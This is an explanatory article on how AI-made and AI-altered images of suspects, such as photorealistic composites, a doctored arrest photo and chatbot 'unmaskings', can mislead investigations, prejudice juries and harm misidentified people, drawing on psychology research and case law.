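Accurate composites had little effect on other witnesses in these studies. If the same is true of lifelike versions, an accurate one would do little for a second witness's memory, and an inaccurate one could mislead it. Realism might increase the harm because a witness may find it harder to dismiss a convincing face, but this is an inference from studies of older composites.

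### How a drawing became a photograph in Saskatchewan

Even when police publish only a drawing of a suspect, a photorealistic version can circulate. According to meadowlakeNOW's *Sask. RCMP warns AI sketch of child luring suspect on social media* (2025), a man lured a child under six to an isolated part of a business property south of Saskatoon, Canada, on 9 May 2025 and exposed himself. He fled into the woods when the child's family interrupted him.

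A week later the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) released a sketch by one of its forensic artists, which MBC Radio's *Updated sketch* (2025) described as an updated version. Somebody then used a police sketch to make an AI image, which spread on social media. According to SaskToday's *RCMP advises public about inaccurate information circulating* (2025), the RCMP said on 24 May that the image did not match what witnesses had told officers, and asked people to stop sharing it.

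Witnesses had described a man about six feet tall with a light complexion, curly blond hair of medium length, no beard and gaps between his teeth. The RCMP did not say which details the image got wrong. But if someone gives a generator only the sketch, without the written description, the software may have to fill in the hair colour and complexion. Unlike in Goodyear, no witness is there to correct the result.

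Police could publish a lifelike version themselves to preempt worse ones made by strangers, and theirs would at least have a witness's approval. But strangers could alter that picture too, as they altered the FBI's photographs of the Kirk suspect. A force that publishes photorealistic faces also loses a simple way to distinguish its images from unofficial ones, such as the RCMP's ability to tell the public that its own picture was the drawing.

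### More attention and more wrong names

Bonasera mainly argues that most people, especially young people, ignore a pencil drawing but stop to look at a realistic face. He is probably right about attention, but the April tips are weak evidence. Vredeveldt and Tredoux write that publishing any composite often brings a deluge of tips. Local television and radio also covered the Goodyear picture because AI had made it, and they are unlikely to do that once such pictures are common.

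More attention helps only if it reaches people who know the culprit and they recognise him. Suppose 50 people know him, each has a chance v of seeing the picture, and each who sees it has a chance r of recognising him and calling the police. The chance of at least one correct tip is

1 − (1 − vr)^50

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people know the suspect, a sketch reaches 5% of them, and one in ten of those who see it would call. The chance of a correct tip is then 22%. If a lifelike version reaches 20% of them and is just as recognisable, the chance rises to 64%. But if people are only a quarter as likely to recognise him from it, the chance stays at 22% despite the wider reach. Wrong tips come from everyone else who sees the picture. If the total audience also grows fourfold, there will be about four times as many wrong tips whether or not the lifelike version is as recognisable,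 and more if realism makes people more confident.

The argument therefore depends on whether a lifelike version is as recognisable as the drawing, and the evidence gives some reason to doubt that it is. *Holistic face processing can inhibit recognition of forensic facial composites* (Hancock, Frowd and colleagues, 2016) found that seeing a composite as a whole face can make it harder to recognise. A viewer who looks at a drawing feature by feature may recognise the mouth even if the nose is wrong, and a seamless photorealistic image probably makes that harder.

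Wrong tips take up detectives' time, and Bonasera said the response to the AI picture was "overwhelming" for them. Goodyear police say they use the pictures only to generate leads, not as grounds for arrest, but a lead can still end in the conviction of an innocent person. Police in the United States arrested Kirk Bloodsworth largely because he resembled a composite of a suspected child murderer. He was given two life terms and spent nine years in prison before his exoneration. In 2018 the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, reported that 69% of 367 cases had involved a mistaken eyewitness and that 27% of those, about 68 cases, had also involved a composite sketch. The figure leaves out cases in which a composite led police to the right person, so it does not show how often composites mislead.

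The images would also be difficult to assess at trial. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, pointed out that a court can judge how much to rely on a human drawing, but that "no one knows how the AI works". Police could reduce the problem by keeping the hand drawing, every version ChatGPT produced and a note of which features the witness had volunteered.

On this evidence, a drawing published with the witness's description is the safer choice, because a ChatGPT version would very likely bring in more wrong tips and it is uncertain whether it would bring in more correct ones. Researchers could easily run a fair test with old drawings from solved cases by showing people who know the convicted person either the drawing or its ChatGPT version and counting the right and wrong names. Goodyear makes at most about seven sketches a year, so comparing the two through its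 own cases would take a very long time.

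## Pretrial publicity and the jury pool

Pictures that spread around the time of an arrest can reach people who later serve on the jury. Pretrial publicity is information about a case, true or false, that potential jurors come across before the trial, including news reports, police statements and social media posts. The jury pool is the group of residents from whom a court chooses jurors.

Someone who scrolls past a fake mugshot has been exposed to it, but it has biased her only if it made her more or less ready to believe that the accused is guilty. It has changed the verdict only if the jury would have decided otherwise without it. Surveys can measure exposure and experiments can measure bias, but nobody can hold the same real trial with and without the publicity, so the evidence on changed verdicts is mostly indirect.

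### What experiments on publicity have found

Most of the research uses mock jurors, volunteers who read or watch a trial and give a verdict that has no consequences. Researchers first show some of them hostile coverage of the accused. *The Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Juror Verdicts* (Steblay and colleagues, 1999) combined 44 tests with 5,755 participants. People who had seen hostile coverage were more likely to vote guilty than people who had seen less of it or none. The average correlation was 0.16, which is modest. If half of all participants convicted and the two groups were the same size, that would mean conviction rates of 58% in the group that saw hostile coverage and 42% in the other group.

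Pretrial publicity had a larger effect on participants who were eligible for jury service than on students, and a larger effect when the coverage included several damaging points. The effect was smaller when participants gave their verdicts after the trial evidence than before it, so the evidence seems to reduce the bias.

In *The Impact of Pretrial Publicity on Mock Juror and Jury Verdicts*, Hoetger, Devine and colleagues (2022) also found that hostile coverage makes a guilty verdict more likely. Their study covers the verdicts of groups as well as individuals.

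Mock trials are short, and the researchers make sure that participants see the publicity. Daftary-Kapur, Penrod and colleagues (2014) tried to get closer to real conditions by having people follow a real New York trial. The 115 who lived in the area had seen the coverage in ordinary life, while the 156 who lived elsewhere saw coverage that the researchers gave them. Both groups leaned to a similar degree towards the side their coverage favoured, and this effect lasted through the trial.

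Studies of actual verdicts are less alarming. Bruschke and Loges (1999) found that US federal murder trials with press coverage did not end in conviction noticeably more often than those without it. Perhaps the courts' safeguards work, or strong evidence usually outweighs the coverage. But the cases that attract reporters may differ in other ways, such as the quality of the defence lawyers, and that could hide an effect.

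### Pictures, tears and skin tone

Some studies suggest that pictures bias people more than words do, though none of them tested AI images. Ogloff and Vidmar (1994) showed people coverage of a Canadian child abuse case on television, in print or both. Television biased them more than print, and they were generally unaware of the bias. Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006) found that mock jurors convicted more often when the trial evidence included photographs, even neutral ones. Jurors were supposed to consider those photographs, though, because they were evidence.

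The effect of false tears in an AI-generated likeness is harder to predict. Heath, Grannemann and Peacock (2004) found that mock jurors thought a defendant who showed more emotion while testifying was less likely to be guilty, at least when the evidence was weak. In South Carolina death penalty cases, Eisenberg, Garvey and Wells (1998) found that jurors who believed the defendant was sorry were more likely to choose a life sentence. Calmness can also count against an innocent person. Many Australians took Lindy Chamberlain's composure as a sign that she had killed her baby, and a jury convicted her in 1982. A court quashed the conviction six years later, after evidence emerged that supported her account of a dingo attack.

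Tears can also look like shame or fear of being caught. The studies concern people testifying or awaiting sentence. An arrest photograph includes no words from the suspect to explain the emotion, so the caption has more influence over how viewers interpret it.

The evidence on skin tone is more consistent. In *Different Shades of Bias* (2010), Levinson and Young gave students an account of an armed robbery and a security camera photograph in which the robber's skin was either lighter or darker. Students who saw the darker version judged ambiguous evidence to be more indicative of guilt. Eberhardt, Davies and colleagues (2006) studied Black men convicted of murdering white victims in Philadelphia. Of the men whom raters considered more stereotypically Black in appearance, 57.5% had received death sentences, compared with 24.4% of the others. The raters considered more than skin tone, and they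 saw the men's actual faces.

In June 1994, long before AI image generators existed, *Time* put a darkened version of O. J. Simpson's mugshot on its cover. *Newsweek* ran the same picture unaltered, so readers who saw both at a newsstand could spot the difference. *Time*'s managing editor apologised, and a jury acquitted Simpson the next year.

### The altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong

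On Sunday 18 January 2026, protesters interrupted a service at Cities Church in St. Paul, Minnesota, because one of its pastors was a senior local official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and former president of the Minneapolis NAACP, helped lead the protest. Federal agents arrested her the following Thursday.

That morning the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph on X of Levy Armstrong under arrest with a neutral expression. About half an hour later, the White House posted what appeared to be the same photograph, but with Levy Armstrong distressed and in tears, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. The caption, as quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), read "ARRESTED far-left agitator Nekima Levy Armstrong for orchestrating church riots in Minnesota."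 Vice President JD Vance reposted the image. Hany Farid told CBS News that somebody had probably edited it with AI.

Martucci wrote in *Experts* that the White House confirmed within hours that it had altered the picture. Its spokesman Kaelan Dorr replied to critics on X: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." A further statement, quoted in NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*, said that the account often posts memes "to effectively communicate our message". NOTUS found the picture highly realistic, with no watermark or other sign of alteration, and noted that the change became apparent only beside the original. The picture was therefore a false depiction rather than a caricature, although calling it a meme suggests that viewers would not take it literally.

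The edit may also have darkened her face. The digital rights group EFF says it did, her lawyers have said the same in court, and a columnist for The Philadelphia Inquirer thought it appeared to. CBS News, which showed the two pictures together, described a change only in her expression. Any darkening would matter because of the skin tone research, but those experiments changed the tone by a known amount, and none of these accounts includes a measurement.

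Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, who was present at the arrest, described her as "calm, rational, and dignified" in The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI*. He told CBS News that the government was "prejudicing the potential jury pool".

A magistrate judge, who handles the early stages of federal cases, ordered her release on the day of her arrest. Prosecutors objected, but District Judge Laura Provinzino upheld the release the next day, calling their arguments that the defendant might flee "simply speculative", Sahan Journal reported. The decision did not depend on the photograph.

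Kushner first used the photograph in court in early February, when he asked for looser release conditions for Levy Armstrong. She needed permission to travel and could not have a gun in her home, while co-accused released on 30 January faced no such restrictions. According to Raw Story's *White House shamed in court for using deep fake*, he cited the altered picture among the signs of the government's "nakedly obvious bad faith" and suggested that the government's conduct might already have influenced the court's gentler treatment of the others. He was not asking the judge to dismiss the charges because of the picture, or to find that it had tainted the jury pool. In April Provinzino (2026) upheld looser conditions for a co-accused, William Kelly, but that order did not concern Levy Armstrong.

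Prosecutors have since expanded the case to 38 people, all of whom have pleaded not guilty. They are charged with conspiracy against religious freedom and with interfering with it at a place of worship. Their *Joint Motion to Dismiss Counts One and Two* puts the combined maximum sentence at 20 years. According to *Minnesota FACE Off* (Bower, Columbus and Edwards, 2026), this appears to be the first criminal prosecution under the worship provisions of a 1994 law better known for protecting abortion clinics. The St. Paul city attorney declined in June to bring state charges, according to *City attorney refuses to prosecute Cities Church protesters* (Biblical Recorder, 2026).

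In November the court held hearings on more than 60 motions, including requests to dismiss the charges as selective or vindictive. MPR News' *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges* (2026) reports no ruling on the photograph. On 10 November Levy Armstrong's lawyers also said that the indictment misquotes her. It quotes her as saying "The time for judgment has come", but the pastor had testified to the grand jury that she said "judgment begins in the House of God", which he recognised as scripture (Burris, in *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations*).

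### From a post on X to a verdict

For the altered picture to help convict her at trial, someone who saw it would have to get onto the jury, think worse of her because of it, and still do so after hearing the evidence.

Most people in Minnesota may never have seen the picture, but a jury has twelve members. If a share p of the pool has seen a picture and been swayed by it, the chance that a randomly chosen jury includes at least one such person is

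1 − (1 − p)^12

If AI-generated likenesses have swayed 1% of the jury pool, the chance that a randomly drawn jury of twelve includes at least one swayed person is about 11%. If they have swayed 5%, the chance is about 46%, or about 27% if questioning removes half of the swayed people. One swayed juror cannot convict alone, because federal juries must be unanimous, so the other eleven would also need to be persuaded by the evidence or by that juror.

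News organisations also debunked the picture quickly by showing it next to the original, and many people must have learned of it only as a fake. Those people may think worse of the government than of Levy Armstrong. But the correction dealt with her face, not with the caption's description of her as an agitator who had orchestrated riots, so a viewer could know the tears were fake and still believe the caption.

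Lawyers disagree about how much the picture matters. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer, told The Intercept that it makes her look weak and scared, and that some people may interpret that as guilt. Ron Kuby, a civil rights lawyer, said he would work to prevent a repeat but that the picture would not lead to dismissal or any meaningful sanction. Both could be right, since a picture can bias some jurors even if a judge does not find that it made the trial unfair.

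Delay may not remedy the effect of publicity, even if jurors forget a post from a year before. In the Steblay analysis, the effect was larger when more time passed between exposure and judgment. One possible reason is that people forget where they learned something faster than they forget the thing itself. Ruva, McEvoy and Bryant (2007) had mock jurors read hostile news articles and later watch a murder trial on video. Some of them later remembered details from the articles as trial evidence, a source error that witnesses also make. A juror could "remember" seeing Levy Armstrong break down in footage of the arrest, though it is unknown whether a single image viewed for a few seconds would stay in memory until trial.

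The picture is also a small part of the publicity. The Justice Department's page on the case, *UNITED STATES vs. Levy-Armstrong et al*, calls the protesters "agitators" who made a "coordinated takeover-style attack". In *Don Lemon's Motion to Dismiss the Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution*, lawyers for Lemon, a journalist who is also accused, list hostile remarks by the president and senior officials and a White House post that joked about his arrest. One false image is therefore unlikely to decide this verdict. A fake mugshot would be more dangerous in a local case where the evidence is evenly balanced and jurors know nothing else about the accused.

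### When a false picture helps the accused

Pretrial publicity can also bias jurors in favour of the accused. Ruva and McEvoy (2008) found that mock jurors who had read sympathetic coverage were less inclined to convict. A badly enhanced picture can have a similar effect without creating sympathy, by making a correct arrest look like a mistake. Some people concluded that police had the wrong man when the suspect arrested for killing Charlie Kirk did not match Grok's version of his face.

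This kind of AI-enhanced picture is potent because verdicts must be unanimous, so one juror who mistakenly believes police arrested the wrong person can prevent a conviction. The prosecution can show the original photograph and explain how enhancement invents a face, but that would take up trial time and might introduce the theory to jurors who had never heard of it.

Levy Armstrong's case shows another way a false picture can backfire on its publishers. Lichtman said he would try to use the picture as evidence of a political prosecution. Most of the accused have asked the court to dismiss the charges as vindictive, according to Raw Story's *'Vindictive' DOJ cases in peril* (2026). That argument concerns the government's motive, so it does not depend on how many potential jurors saw the picture. However, a mocking post by a communications office is weak evidence of why prosecutors brought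 charges, and lawyers regard vindictive prosecution as hard to prove.

### What makes a trial unfair in the United States

The US Constitution guarantees an impartial jury, but jurors may know about the case. The Supreme Court held in *Irvin v. Dowd* that a juror who has formed an impression or opinion may serve if they can set it aside and decide on the evidence. The accused can show actual prejudice, meaning that biased people sat on the jury. In extreme cases, a court will presume prejudice from the publicity itself.

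| Case | Publicity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961) | Officials announced that Irvin had confessed to six murders | Conviction overturned, because eight of the twelve jurors had already thought him guilty |
| *Rideau v. Louisiana* (1963) | A local television station showed a filmed jail confession three times | Conviction overturned without examining what jurors said under questioning |
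| *Sheppard v. Maxwell* (1966) | Months of hostile coverage, and reporters crowding the courtroom | Conviction overturned, because the judge had failed to control the publicity and the courtroom |
| *Murphy v. Florida* (1975) | Reports of the accused's earlier crimes | Conviction upheld, because knowing his record did not in itself make jurors partial |
| *Skilling v. United States* (2010) | Intense coverage in Houston of the collapse of the energy company Enron | Conviction upheld, because the circumstances did not justify presuming prejudice and the judge had screened jurors adequately |

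The *Skilling* majority considered the size of the community, the kind of publicity, the time that had passed, and whether the jury's verdict showed signs of bias. Houston had about 4.5 million people, the coverage contained no confession, more than four years had passed, and the jury acquitted Skilling on nine counts. A single false image would rarely establish prejudice under these factors. Minnesota is a large state, and more than nine months passed between the White House post and the November hearings. In the defendant's favour, the Court in *Murphy* distinguished largely factual publicity from inflammatory publicity, and an invented breakdown has no factual value.

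*Rideau* is the closest precedent for a synthetic video. Viewers in one Louisiana parish watched a suspect's filmed confession, and the Court thought the later trial could be little more than a formality. A convincing AI video of a confession that never happened might have the same effect if it were broadcast widely in a small community. No court seems bound to treat the two alike, but fabrication makes the prejudice worse, since a real confession at least came from the accused.

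The federal court in Minnesota has ruled on a related request from another man. In January Pam Bondi, then attorney general, posted about the arrest of 16 people in Minneapolis. One of them, Joshua Doyle, said she had also posted a booking-style photograph of him. He asked the court to bar further government statements about him and to make her delete the posts. Magistrate Judge Elsa Bullard refused in May, in a decision reproduced in Volokh (2026), *Court Refuses to Order Pam Bondi to Delete Tweeted Booking Photos*. She found the two posts far less extensive than the publicity in *Beck v. Washington* (1962), in which the Supreme Court upheld a conviction. She added that deletion would not help if others had reposted them, and that jury selection was the best guard against prejudice. Doyle's photograph was genuine, so he could not argue that it misled anyone about what had happened.

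### Whether the remedies work

Judges rely on jury selection more than any other remedy for pretrial publicity. The judge, and often the lawyers, question potential jurors and dismiss those who cannot be fair. This depends on people knowing and admitting their biases. Moran and Cutler (1991) surveyed residents about two real cases and found that those who knew more about a case were more likely to think the accused guilty, but no more likely to say that they could not be impartial. Dexter, Cutler and Moran (1992) tested longer, more searching questioning on mock jurors. It made them less inclined to blame the accused overall, but those who had seen hostile publicity still blamed the accused more than those who had not.

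In *Mu'Min v. Virginia* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require judges to ask jurors about the content of the publicity they have seen, as long as the jurors say they can be impartial. Such questions are worth asking when a synthetic likeness has circulated. A juror who has seen only the White House version of the arrest will not know that it is fake, so the lawyers would need to ask what she remembers of the arrest and what the accused looked like. The judge should question jurors individually, because asking about "the fake picture" in front of the panel would tell the others about it.

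Moving the trial, known as a change of venue, works best when the publicity is local. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, a judge moved Timothy McVeigh's trial to Denver, noting that television had regularly reused footage of him in custody. Moving a trial helps less when the publicity comes from a post on a national account, although people elsewhere may still have paid less attention to it than the accused's neighbours did.

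*Pretrial Publicity, Judicial Remedies, and Jury Bias* (1990), by Kramer, Kerr and Carroll, compared factual publicity, which contained incriminating information, with emotional publicity, which aroused feelings against the accused without incriminating him. A delay of several days before the trial removed the effect of the factual publicity but not of the emotional publicity. The sobbing picture resembles emotional publicity because it contains no information about the charge.

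In the same experiment, the judge's instructions to ignore the publicity did not reduce either kind of bias, and deliberation increased it. Participants who favoured conviction seemed to become more persuasive, or harder to persuade, after hostile publicity. A later meta-analysis by Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) covered 48 studies of a similar instruction, to disregard inadmissible evidence. The instruction did not eliminate the influence of that evidence, but jurors may comply better when the judge gives a reason.

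That last result is mildly encouraging for AI images, because a judge can give jurors an unusually good reason to disregard them. Jurors can more easily accept that an event did not happen than follow a rule of evidence that asks them to ignore something true. But most jurors may not have seen the image, and telling all of them about it would spread it. On this evidence, the best approach is for a judge to question jurors individually about images, give a specific correction to anyone who has seen one, and replace any juror who believed it.

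### Who has to keep quiet

Preventing prejudicial publicity would be better than trying to remedy its effects. Under the American Bar Association's model rules of professional conduct, on which states base their own, lawyers in a case must not make public statements that are substantially likely to prejudice it. Prosecutors must also avoid comments likely to heighten "public condemnation of the accused", and must take reasonable care to prevent police, employees and others associated with them from making such comments. In *Gentile v. State Bar of Nevada* (1991), the Supreme Court held that states may restrict lawyers' public statements under a less demanding standard than the one that protects the press.

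Some courts add their own rules on pretrial publicity. A federal court rule in Manhattan covers lawyers and the non-lawyers they supervise. Luigi Mangione is accused of murdering a health insurance executive there. In September 2025, Judge Margaret Garnett warned prosecutors that further remarks by officials linking him to "left-wing" extremism could have consequences, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Remarks on Mangione Draw Judge’s Rebuke* (2025).

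The person who posts a doctored photograph for the White House may be neither a lawyer in the case nor under a prosecutor's supervision. The Justice Department's publicity regulation, under which staff should not release photographs of an accused person unless doing so serves law enforcement, binds only that department. A judge might treat the White House communications office as "associated with" the prosecution, especially if the two coordinated an arrest announcement. Without evidence of coordination, that would be hard to justify.

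The Court in *Sheppard* also said that the trial judge could have barred statements by lawyers, parties, witnesses and court officials. In a federal prosecution the party is the United States, so a defence lawyer could argue that an order against the party covers the White House. The government would reply that such an order interferes with the president's speech and with the separation of powers. A judge would probably find it easier to act against the prosecutors, for example by ordering them to disclose their contacts with the communications office. Neither kind of order would cover a private Facebook page, whose owner has no connection with the case and, if in the United States, has First Amendment protection against prior restraint.

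### Contempt of court in England

In English law, the Contempt of Court Act 1981 makes it contempt for anyone to publish something that creates a substantial risk of seriously prejudicing active proceedings, whether or not they intended to. A criminal case becomes active when the suspect is arrested or a court issues a warrant, so the law protects suspects before they are charged. A publisher has a defence if, after taking all reasonable care, it did not know and had no reason to suspect that proceedings were active. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and an unlimited fine.

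The case of Christopher Jefferies shows why the protection starts so early. Newspapers vilified him after Bristol police arrested him in December 2010 over the murder of his tenant Joanna Yeates. He was innocent, and a jury later convicted another man. In 2011 the High Court fined the *Daily Mirror*'s publisher £50,000 and *The Sun*'s publisher £18,000 for contempt, even though Jefferies never faced trial.

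In another case from 2011, the High Court found the publishers of the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun* in contempt because their websites had briefly carried a photograph of Ryan Ward, then on trial for murder, posing with a gun. The trial had continued because no juror had seen the photograph, but the Act punishes the risk of prejudice as well as actual prejudice. An American court reviewing a conviction would ask whether the jury had been fair, and in Ward's case it would have found that the jury was.

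A fake mugshot or a fabricated confession could also be contempt, because the test does not depend on whether the material is genuine. But judges weigh the size of the audience and the time left before trial. A picture that a minister's office altered on the day of an arrest might not be contempt if the trial was a year away, particularly if newspapers had exposed the alteration at once. The Act is also of little use against an anonymous page run from abroad.

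The Law Commission, which advises on changes to the law of England and Wales, consulted in 2024 on replacing the division between civil and criminal contempt with clearer categories, including one for publications that threaten active proceedings. It published the first part of its final report in November 2025.

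## Damage to reputations, and whether corrections repair it

A false image can do most of its damage among the customers, employers and neighbours of the person depicted, whether or not a trial follows. Courts can ask jurors which pictures they have seen, but nobody asks these other groups.

How much a correction can repair depends on whom the image has hurt. A fact-checker can completely clear an uninvolved person who looks like an invented face or whose name has been attached to it. When a picture shows an accused person doing or feeling something they did not, the correction has to repeat that the authorities really did arrest them. An invented face can also hurt a group if viewers decide that it looks foreign or belongs to a particular ethnicity, and until police find the culprit, nobody can prove that he is not a member of that group.

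### Two men named Steve Grove

On 7 January 2026, an ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old US citizen, as she started to drive away from agents in Minneapolis. He wore a mask in the bystander video that people shared. Social media users uploaded frames from the video to Grok and asked it to remove the mask, and Grok generated the hidden part of his face, as Tuquero (2026) reported for PolitiFact in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*. Some versions showed him smiling, and others showed him pointing or holding his phone in both hands.

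Unmasking software can only invent the hidden part of a face, but people used the pictures to look for a real man. Duke's *Fact Check: Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent* reports that one X post asked whether anyone had seen "this guy". By that evening, posts were calling the agent Steve Grove. Thompson's *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent* (2026) describes a Facebook post that paired the name with one of the pictures and urged readers to contact the county prosecutor and demand charges against Grove.

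Nobody has established where the name "Steve Grove" came from. Hillis (2026) reports in *False Identification of ICE Shooter as "Steve Grove" Targets Unrelated Individuals* that Renée DiResta, who studies disinformation, thinks users probably ran an AI-made face through a reverse image search, which returned the name. If so, the invented face led to the false accusation. But this is a guess, and somebody may have chosen the name for an unrelated reason and used the picture to illustrate it.

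Tuquero judged that one man with that name does resemble the pictures. Steven Grove owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and retired from the Army National Guard in 2023 after 23 years. He told PolitiFact that he had never been to Minnesota. On the morning after the shooting, he found accusations all over his personal and business Facebook pages, and he and his family received threats, Hillis reported. He told a local newspaper that he never goes by "Steve" and has "20 inches of hair", according to MPR News' *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*. Facebook's owner, Meta, then removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal, and a fact-check establishing his innocence could not restore the account.

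The other Steve Grove is the publisher and chief executive of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. Hillis summarises his account, in which one post proposed to "find his address and whole history" and thousands of hostile posts followed. The newspaper said in response on 8 January that the agent had no known affiliation with it.

Neither man had to look much like the agent to become a target. For the publisher, sharing the name was enough. Resemblance could have made targets of many others, because a face that one person in a million resembles would still have about 340 lookalikes in the United States.

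### An invented brow in Tongyeong

At about 2 a.m. on 10 June 2026, somebody broke into a house in a rural village in Tongyeong, South Korea, and killed the woman in her sixties who lived there. Security cameras recorded a figure in a hat, mask and gloves. Later that month, a picture that supposedly showed the killer spread on Instagram. According to *Fake suspect photos spread on social media amid Tongyeong murder mystery* (Lee, 2026), it showed a heavyset man whose eyes, eyebrows and brow ridge were clearly visible above his mask. The genuine footage did not show that part of his face clearly, so whoever made the picture had invented those features.

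Commenters decided that the man looked foreign, and one wrote that his eyes and build made him look like a Central Asian migrant worker. Police told Herald Business, which published Lee's article, that they had neither supplied nor obtained the picture. The newspaper concluded that somebody had probably made it with AI or other editing software, so AI was likely, but not certainly, involved. The regional broadcaster KNN reported that the fake was adding to residents' distress while the city arranged counselling and more cameras (이 (2026), in *'통영 60대 살인사건' 20일째 범인 오리무중*).

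The comments were based on the man's eyes and build, and both were unreliable. On 3 August police announced that he was about 175 centimetres tall and of ordinary build. They had corrected the footage, which exaggerated his size, and the National Forensic Service had cross-checked the result, as 박 (2026) reported in *통영 살인 용의자 신체 특징 공개*. The police therefore also used software to improve a picture, but they used it to take a measurement rather than to produce a face.

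Police released the genuine footage on 27 July and had received 116 tips by the evening of 2 August, but still did not know who the man was. Kim (2026) reported in *‘Unanswered Questions’ Dives Into Unsolved Tongyeong Murder Case Amid Rife Rumors* that rumours about the case were continuing a week later.

The news reports describe suspicion of migrant workers but no attacks on them. The suspicion is still harmful and hard to dispel. Police could say that the eyes were invented, which removes the reason for suspecting Central Asians, but they could not say that the killer was Korean. Experiments on skin tone suggest that a suspect's apparent ethnicity can affect how people read ambiguous evidence, though the experiments tested judgments of one accused man, not of a whole community.

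### Whether viewers can spot an AI-made face

Two recent studies suggest that most viewers cannot reliably recognise a synthetic face. If they could, fewer would need a correction. Both studies included "super-recognisers", people who score exceptionally well on tests of recognising and comparing faces.

Dunn, White and colleagues, in *Too good to be true* (2026), tested 36 super-recognisers and 89 motivated volunteers with somewhat above-average ability. Each judged 200 faces, half of them photographs of white men and women and half AI-generated. The volunteers were right 50.7% of the time, no better than chance, and the super-recognisers 57.3%, according to Dolan (2026), in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*. Super-recognisers were more often right when they felt sure, but the volunteers' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Combining the answers of eight super-recognisers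 improved the result, but combining the volunteers' answers did not.

The researchers removed faces with obvious flaws before the test (Gilbert, 2026, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*). This makes the test harder than judging everything a generator produces, but the remaining faces are a fair approximation of pictures that spread widely, since people are less likely to share obviously flawed ones.

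Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested 664 people, 283 of them super-recognisers. Some participants saw one face at a time and decided whether it was real. Others saw a real face and a synthetic one side by side and tried to pick out the synthetic one. Separate groups did the same tasks after about five minutes of training, in which the researchers pointed out typical errors in synthetic faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, and gave feedback on ten practice faces.

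| Task | Group | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One face: share of synthetic faces caught | Super-recognisers | 41% | 64% |
| One face: share of synthetic faces caught | Ordinary participants | 30–31% | 51% |
| Two faces: correct choices | Super-recognisers | 54% | 64% |
| Two faces: correct choices | Ordinary participants | 42% | 48% |

The percentages for the single-face task leave out how often people called a real face fake, so they don't measure overall accuracy. The paired task is easier to interpret because guessing would give 50%. Untrained ordinary participants scored below 50% because they found the synthetic face more convincing than the photograph, an effect psychologists call AI hyperrealism.

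The rise from about 31% to 51% also overstates how much participants improved. Training made them more willing to call any face fake, which catches more synthetic faces even if they cannot tell the difference. After allowing for this, Gray and colleagues found that training had brought ordinary people from worse than chance only up to chance, so they still could not tell synthetic faces from real ones.

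Both studies used older generators. Gray and colleagues used StyleGAN3 and report that Dunn and colleagues used its predecessor, StyleGAN2. These programs generate portraits of people who don't exist, whereas people now ask chatbots to sharpen security camera frames or put real people in prison jumpsuits. Newer software should make more convincing faces, and people's failure to tell ChatGPT's pictures of celebrities from photographs supports this. But a fabricated arrest scene offers clues that a cropped portrait lacks, such as the jumbled height chart behind Dezi Freeman. Participants also knew that some of the faces were fake, while someone scrolling through news of a shooting may not consider that possibility.

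The studies suggest one reason an invented face might endanger strangers. Dunn and colleagues found that AI faces are "hyper-average", meaning their proportions are unusually close to the middle of the human range. If enhanced and unmasked faces share this tendency, they will resemble more people than a typical real face does. Nobody has tested this on pictures of suspects.

Recognizing that an image was made with AI is also not enough when viewers trust the AI. One person who shared the invented face of the masked agent wrote that Grok had removed the mask. A reader who thinks Grok can reveal a covered face would take that as a reason to believe the picture.

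### What a warning leaves behind

The continued influence effect is the tendency of false information to keep shaping judgments after it has been corrected. Someone might accept that Steven Grove was not the agent and still feel uneasy about buying a gun from him. The effect is well established for written misinformation, and *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) refers to "myriad studies" of it. Jurors have similar difficulty disregarding inadmissible evidence.

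One explanation is that people build a mental model of an event, and a correction leaves a gap in it. If a witness's accusation about who drove a car turns out to be false, people no longer know who drove it. They find such gaps uncomfortable and fill them with whatever information they have, including the discredited accusation.

Clark and Lewandowsky tested the effect with fabricated confessions in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). In two experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video in which a fictional official, John Carter, seemed to admit on hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. The researchers had swapped one actor's face for another's. Some participants first read a specific warning that this video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or no warning.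 A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. A third experiment, in Britain, used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat.

Participants then rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning impossible to say, and explained their answers. The table shows how many thought the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

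| What participants saw | Bribe, 175 people | Bribe, 275 people | Eating meat, 223 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession drowned out | 12.0% | 10.4% | – |
| Deepfake, no warning | – | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | – | 62.5% | – |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real video, no warning | – | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real video, specific (false) warning | – | 65.8% | 78.9% |

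In the 275-person experiment, the specific warning removed a little over 60% of the deepfake's effect. The deepfake raised the average guilt rating from −0.29 to 2.14 without the warning, and to 0.62 with it. But about half of the warned participants still relied on the confession. Disbelief in the warning does not explain this. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned participants agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still concluded from it that Carter was guilty. Warned participants also thought him less suitable for public office than the control group did.

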